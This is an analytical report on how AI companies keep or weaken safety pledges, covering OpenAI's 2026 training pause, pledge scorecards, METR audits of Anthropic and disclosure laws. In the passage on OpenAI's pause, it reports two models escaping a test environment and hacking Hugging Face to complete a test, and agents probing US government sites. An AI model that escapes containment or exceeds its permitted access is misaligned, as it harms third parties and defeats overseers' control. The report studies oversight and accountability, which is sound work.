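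More recent documents have been published on time. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that a system card would accompany the launch of the company's next model. *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of that model, GPT-6 Astra, two days later, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the same date. The card is more than 70 pages long and covers outside tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI models. Google also published its safety report for Gemini 4 Argon on time. California already required a report at release by then, so these two cases are weak evidence that a voluntary promise would have held.

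### OpenAI's training halt in August 2026

The most demanding pledge in the group is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which requires the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its Critical threshold until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

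The order of events in 2026 matters for deciding whether OpenAI kept this promise:

- **July:** Two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Neither was Astra. The models were looking for material that would help them complete the test.
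- **7 August:** OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.
- **18 August:** OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold.
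- **28 August:** The company restarted the large run.
- **1 September:** OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating.

OpenAI held back its largest run while it only suspected that Astra was Critical, which was sooner than the framework's wording required. It had restarted the run by the time it announced the rating. The "halt" was also only partial, because some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls. The framework lets development resume once the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI began listing new controls on 7 August. A separate passage requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, but the company itself judges whether they do.

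The framework may not have caused the two-week pause. OpenAI linked the pause to the Hugging Face attack, which had exposed gaps in OpenAI's security and in its monitoring of training. This is good evidence that the company learned, because it could name what it had learned and it tightened its rules in response. The pause also resembles NASA's decisions to ground the shuttle for clear dangers but keep flying through ambiguous ones, since an attack on another company is a very clear warning.

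OpenAI wrote that the stronger security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business site Yicai, describes the commercial pressure at the time. OpenAI's revenue had grown by 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's was above $11.5 billion. OpenAI's operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion, and some investors were disappointed. OpenAI slowed down even though it was behind Anthropic in revenue, which counts against the view that competition rules out restraint. Altman wrote that the company would "act unilaterally" until the industry agreed on shared standards.

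The pause still had limited consequences for OpenAI. Altman expected the next model soon and said the pause would affect later releases. Astra came out less than four weeks after the first warning. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed hacks by their own models that summer, so OpenAI may have expected its rivals to face similar delays.

Outsiders could check only the announcements, not the training. 刘 quotes commenters who asked what evidence they could have that the new safeguards were good enough, and one who wondered whether "paused for safety" might become a standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly. Nobody has shown that OpenAI used the pause as such an excuse, but these are fair objections to treating the pledge as easy to check, and they apply equally to Anthropic's delay in November.

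The rule may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework now that its models were approaching the highest thresholds. The rewrite could make the rule stricter, since the company said it wanted safeguards that went beyond the current version. But Anthropic rewrote its pause commitment as its models approached the higher thresholds, and a comparison of OpenAI's old and new texts will be better evidence than either company's description of its intentions.

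In September OpenAI paused again, stopping training of its latest models after its agents behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. It said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Days later it delayed a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Jain gave no number for the bar, so outsiders could not check it. Neither main explanation predicts that such a standard would delay a release.

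### Seven pledges side by side

The costs in this table are rough judgements, because no company has published what keeping any of these promises would have cost.

| Pledge | Measure | Could outsiders see it? | Cost to the company | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 20% of secured compute for superintelligence alignment | A percentage | No | High | Team never got close, sources say; OpenAI says it upholds a broader version |
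| OpenAI: no military use | Flat prohibition | The wording, yes; compliance, only partly | Lost contracts | Deleted in 2024; weapons rule kept |
| Google: no weapons or abusive surveillance | Flat prohibition | The wording, yes; compliance, only partly | Lost contracts | Removed in 2025 |
| Google: safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | A document, with no fixed date | Yes | Low, unless it delays a release | About three weeks after release |
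| xAI: revised framework within three months | A date | Yes | Low | More than three months late |
| OpenAI: system card at Astra's launch | A date | Yes | Low, unless it delays a release | Kept |
| OpenAI: halt development at Critical | Flat prohibition | Announcements only | High | Partial halt, before the rating was certain; rule under revision |

Seven cases are enough to refute the strongest version of the claim, that only hard-to-measure promises erode. xAI's missed deadline is almost enough by itself, because the date was exact and meeting it would have required little sacrifice. The two military bans show that easily checked promises also erode when keeping them requires a large sacrifice.

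These seven pledges can't show how often easily checked promises fail, or whether vague ones fail more. Reporters look for broken pledges and companies advertise the ones they keep, so the mix of outcomes in the table depends on which pledges they publicized. The study of emissions targets that expired in 2020 is a better guide to how often promises fail, because it covered a large group of companies whether or not anyone had complained about them. Three of the seven pledges also come from the same few months of 2025 and three from OpenAI's safety work, so they are not seven independent tests.

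OpenAI could still settle the argument over its compute pledge by publishing how much compute it had secured by July 2023, how much it has since used to align superintelligence, and what it counted in each figure. The pledge's four years end in July 2027.

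## Outside scoring, audits and reporting laws for AI companies

Seven well-known pledges are too few to show how AI companies treat their safety commitments in general. Several groups have tried to judge the companies more systematically, mostly by scoring what they publish. A few evaluators have also examined a company's non-public evidence, and new laws will require some outside checks.

### Four scorecards

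Researchers score a company by replacing its broad promises with narrow questions that an outsider can answer. In 2023, AI companies began signing eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to protect the weights of their unreleased models. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split this commitment into three yes-or-no questions, on cybersecurity, detecting insider threats and limiting access to the weights. They split up the other seven commitments the same way and answered all 30 questions for 16 companies, using only what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024.

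The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest and Apple lowest, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so this low score doesn't show whether a company neglects security or just doesn't disclose what it does. The companies had promised to publish information under just one of the eight commitments, and describing their defences could help a thief. Good security is expensive and hard for outsiders to see, so the score seems to support the claim that companies neglect hard-to-measure commitments, but undisclosed security work could also explain it.

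Three other scorecards cover different ground. The Future of Life Institute's average is calculated from its published scores.

| Scorecard | What it scores | Companies | Typical score | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Public evidence of keeping the White House commitments | 16 | 53% (average) | OpenAI, 83% | Apple, 13% |
| Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | The text of safety frameworks | 12 | 18% (median) | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
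| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | Disclosure about models and their effects | 13 | 41 out of 100 (average) | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |
| Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 | Safety practices, as graded by experts | 9 | 1.27 out of 4.3 (average) | Anthropic, 2.66 | Mistral, 0.33 |

Stelling and colleagues used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They calculated that a company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

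This imaginary company would score 75% on governance, which includes having a risk officer and an internal audit, but only 39% on risk analysis, which includes setting a limit on acceptable risk. Even the most willing companies may promise less where measurement is hard. But the median company scored about as badly on governance (20%) as on risk analysis (17%), so most companies promised little even where outsiders could easily have checked.

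*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored companies on disclosure rather than safety. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Some of the fall may have come from rewriting many of the questions and scoring a different set of companies, but some of it was a real drop in disclosure. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model in 2024 but not in 2025, though these are plain numbers that are easy to publish.

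The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on judgement. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded companies from A+ to F in six areas, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got above a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

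The institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The report agrees with the comparisons of successive frameworks, but it is hardly independent evidence, because the reviewers were judging the same documents.

### Whether scorecards reward documents over practice

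A company can raise most of these scores by writing more. Wang and colleagues ignored leaks and news reports because they thought this was fairer, but it left each company in control of its own score. Kahn's report that OpenAI had deprived its Superalignment team of computing power would not have counted. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher if they prepared their own transparency reports and spent more effort discussing them with the researchers.

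The Future of Life Institute gives companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Endorsing the statement is more a policy position than a safety practice. Three Chinese companies and Mistral have no safety frameworks, but they scored slightly higher in that area because they had signed general commitments.

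Scorecards do more harm if companies neglect their actual safety practices to improve their documents, as law schools neglected their missions to rise in the rankings. There is some evidence that companies respond to scoring. In 2024, they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the transparency index's 100 indicators, and some set up internal procedures for reporting to it. Nobody has shown that this took effort away from safety work.

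Companies also seem to have responded weakly to being scored. Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum in 2025, and all five landed in the middle of the index. They suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. If so, scorecards have too little influence to distort or improve safety work much. The top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses, which may care more about disclosure.

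A scorecard can cover more than company documents if it includes evidence that companies would prefer to leave out. The Future of Life Institute used investigative journalism in its scorecard, and its reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, even though they thought the company's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper. The institute still had to assume that official company reports were truthful. It also acknowledges that its focus on what it can document may undervalue safety culture.

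### Numerical thresholds and expert judgement

The institute wants Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with "quantitative and risk-tied ones", and it gives OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta similar advice. It argues that outsiders can't scrutinise a threshold unless they know what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. Stelling and colleagues add that an explicit limit makes it easier to see when a company has weakened its standards.

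The case against numbers is that nobody knows how to measure the most important risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled method for telling whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but they may have trained their models to do well on those tests. Setting a numerical threshold on such a test would probably make it a less reliable measure, as Goodhart's law predicts.

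Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on experts' opaque judgement, and that the evidence should be public. She also worries that people are discussing auditing before the science is ready for it, because companies rarely make claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute.

Anthropic has already tried a numerical threshold in its policy, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In August 2026, it reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version of the same document was less certain, with a central estimate just under two and a figure above two considered plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative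 than "less than two".

METR later made its own estimate from scores on an index of model capabilities. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), these scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

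The exact number gave METR something definite to object to, but it did not settle the matter, because the uncertainty in the measurement was much larger than the distance from the threshold. If Anthropic had said only that progress was not yet "substantially" faster, a private estimate just under two would not have contradicted that claim.

### Auditors with inside access

METR could make these comparisons only because Anthropic let it see unpublished evidence. METR has reviewed parts of two risk reports, which Anthropic now publishes under its safety policy, and reached much the same conclusion each time.

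In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed mainly because of its own tests and because there was no public sign that the model had automated a key field.

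The next risk report appeared in August. A blog summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months and that affected its assessment of chemical and biological risk. Comparing policy documents could not have revealed this gap, because it was a failure of practice.

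In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of the new rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

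This agreement is less reassuring than it sounds. If the risk is low because the models are limited, it will rise as they improve unless the safeguards do too.

The October review was light, based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. By then, METR had begun a much deeper investigation. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

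Anthropic kept the right to redact, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and say that Anthropic had redacted evidence behind them.

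Readers therefore learned more about METR's evidence when METR had seen less. Outsiders with deep access can assess whether a company's judgement is sound, but only a few get that access, and everyone else has to trust them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts this trade-off, arguing that some safety information would be useful to malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

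*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR also had only about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff on the project. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its supervisor, Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time.

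METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models. It has also published several findings unfavorable to Anthropic, which is some evidence of independence, but none of those findings obliged the company to do anything.

### What staff may tell an auditor

Auditors also depend on employees who know where to look and feel free to talk. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

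OpenAI said an investigation had found that three safety researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say what information the researchers had shared.

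The researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that, according to Korbak, OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. In the letter, the researchers said that Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

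Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the three researchers shared and what the rules said. A company has good reasons to control confidential information, and someone can break a reasonable rule while trying to make AI safer. But even if OpenAI was justified, the dismissals could weaken later audits, because employees who don't know which conversations with evaluators might get them fired will probably say less. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to work as they had before, though the three are not neutral witnesses.

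California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) protects employees responsible for managing severe risks if they report a serious danger to their managers, the state's attorney general or federal authorities. It does not protect them for talking to a nonprofit such as METR.

### What the laws require

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. It allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue about every eleven minutes in the second quarter of 2026. Companies might come to see a fine this small as the price of breaking a commitment, as parents in Haifa did with the fine for picking up their children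 late.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and requires them to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

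Companies can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must supply the EU's AI Office with a framework that meets set criteria for managing risk. In the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, companies promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

These rules could encourage vague promises, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework takes on more legal risk with precise ones. The company might also keep its stricter promises out of the document that the law covers. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays an accusation close to this from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policy work. Calvin complains that the company wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, and that this framework has no binding provisions on internal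 use of its models. Amodei defended the second framework as necessary for flexibility.

Vague promises would also be a problem for compulsory audits. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own framework can confirm that a review took place, but can't fail the company for not doing something it said it "may" do. METR tried to judge whether the risk was actually low, which is harder, and could give only a best guess.

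### Justifying a change or listing every change

A law can make a company explain why it changed its framework without making it say everything that changed.

| Law or pledge | Must the company justify a change? | Must it list every change? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, within 30 days of a material change | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, on California's model | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Probably, as its rules resemble California's | Probably not |
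| EU Code of Practice | Yes, in a changelog | It must describe how the framework changed, but not item by item |
| White House accord | Not under the pledge on evaluators | Not under the pledge on evaluators |

A company could meet a duty to justify its changes by publishing an essay about its general approach and still leave out many of the changes, as Anthropic did with version 3.0. SB 53 has not obviously made companies more forthcoming. By Zhu's strict measure, 60% of material changes were silent in the three revisions before the law took effect, and 67% were in the five after. However, these revisions came from different companies, and eight are too few to judge the law.

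The EU's changelog comes closest to a full list of changes, because it must cover how the framework changed as well as why. But signatories must give it only to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary of the framework.

A stricter law could require the company to publish a redline and list each material change, stating whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Software can produce a redline in seconds, but labelling each change would take more work and lead to disputes, as Zhu's difficulties in classifying them show. A company might also move a promise into a document that the law did not cover, so the list would have to include companion documents and show where each promise had moved.

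This duty would be unusually legible, because deleted sentences are easy to verify and listing them requires no estimate of risk. It would not stop a company from weakening its framework, and it would not reveal promises that the company had stopped keeping but left in the text. Anthropic's classifier gap, for example, would not have appeared in any redline.
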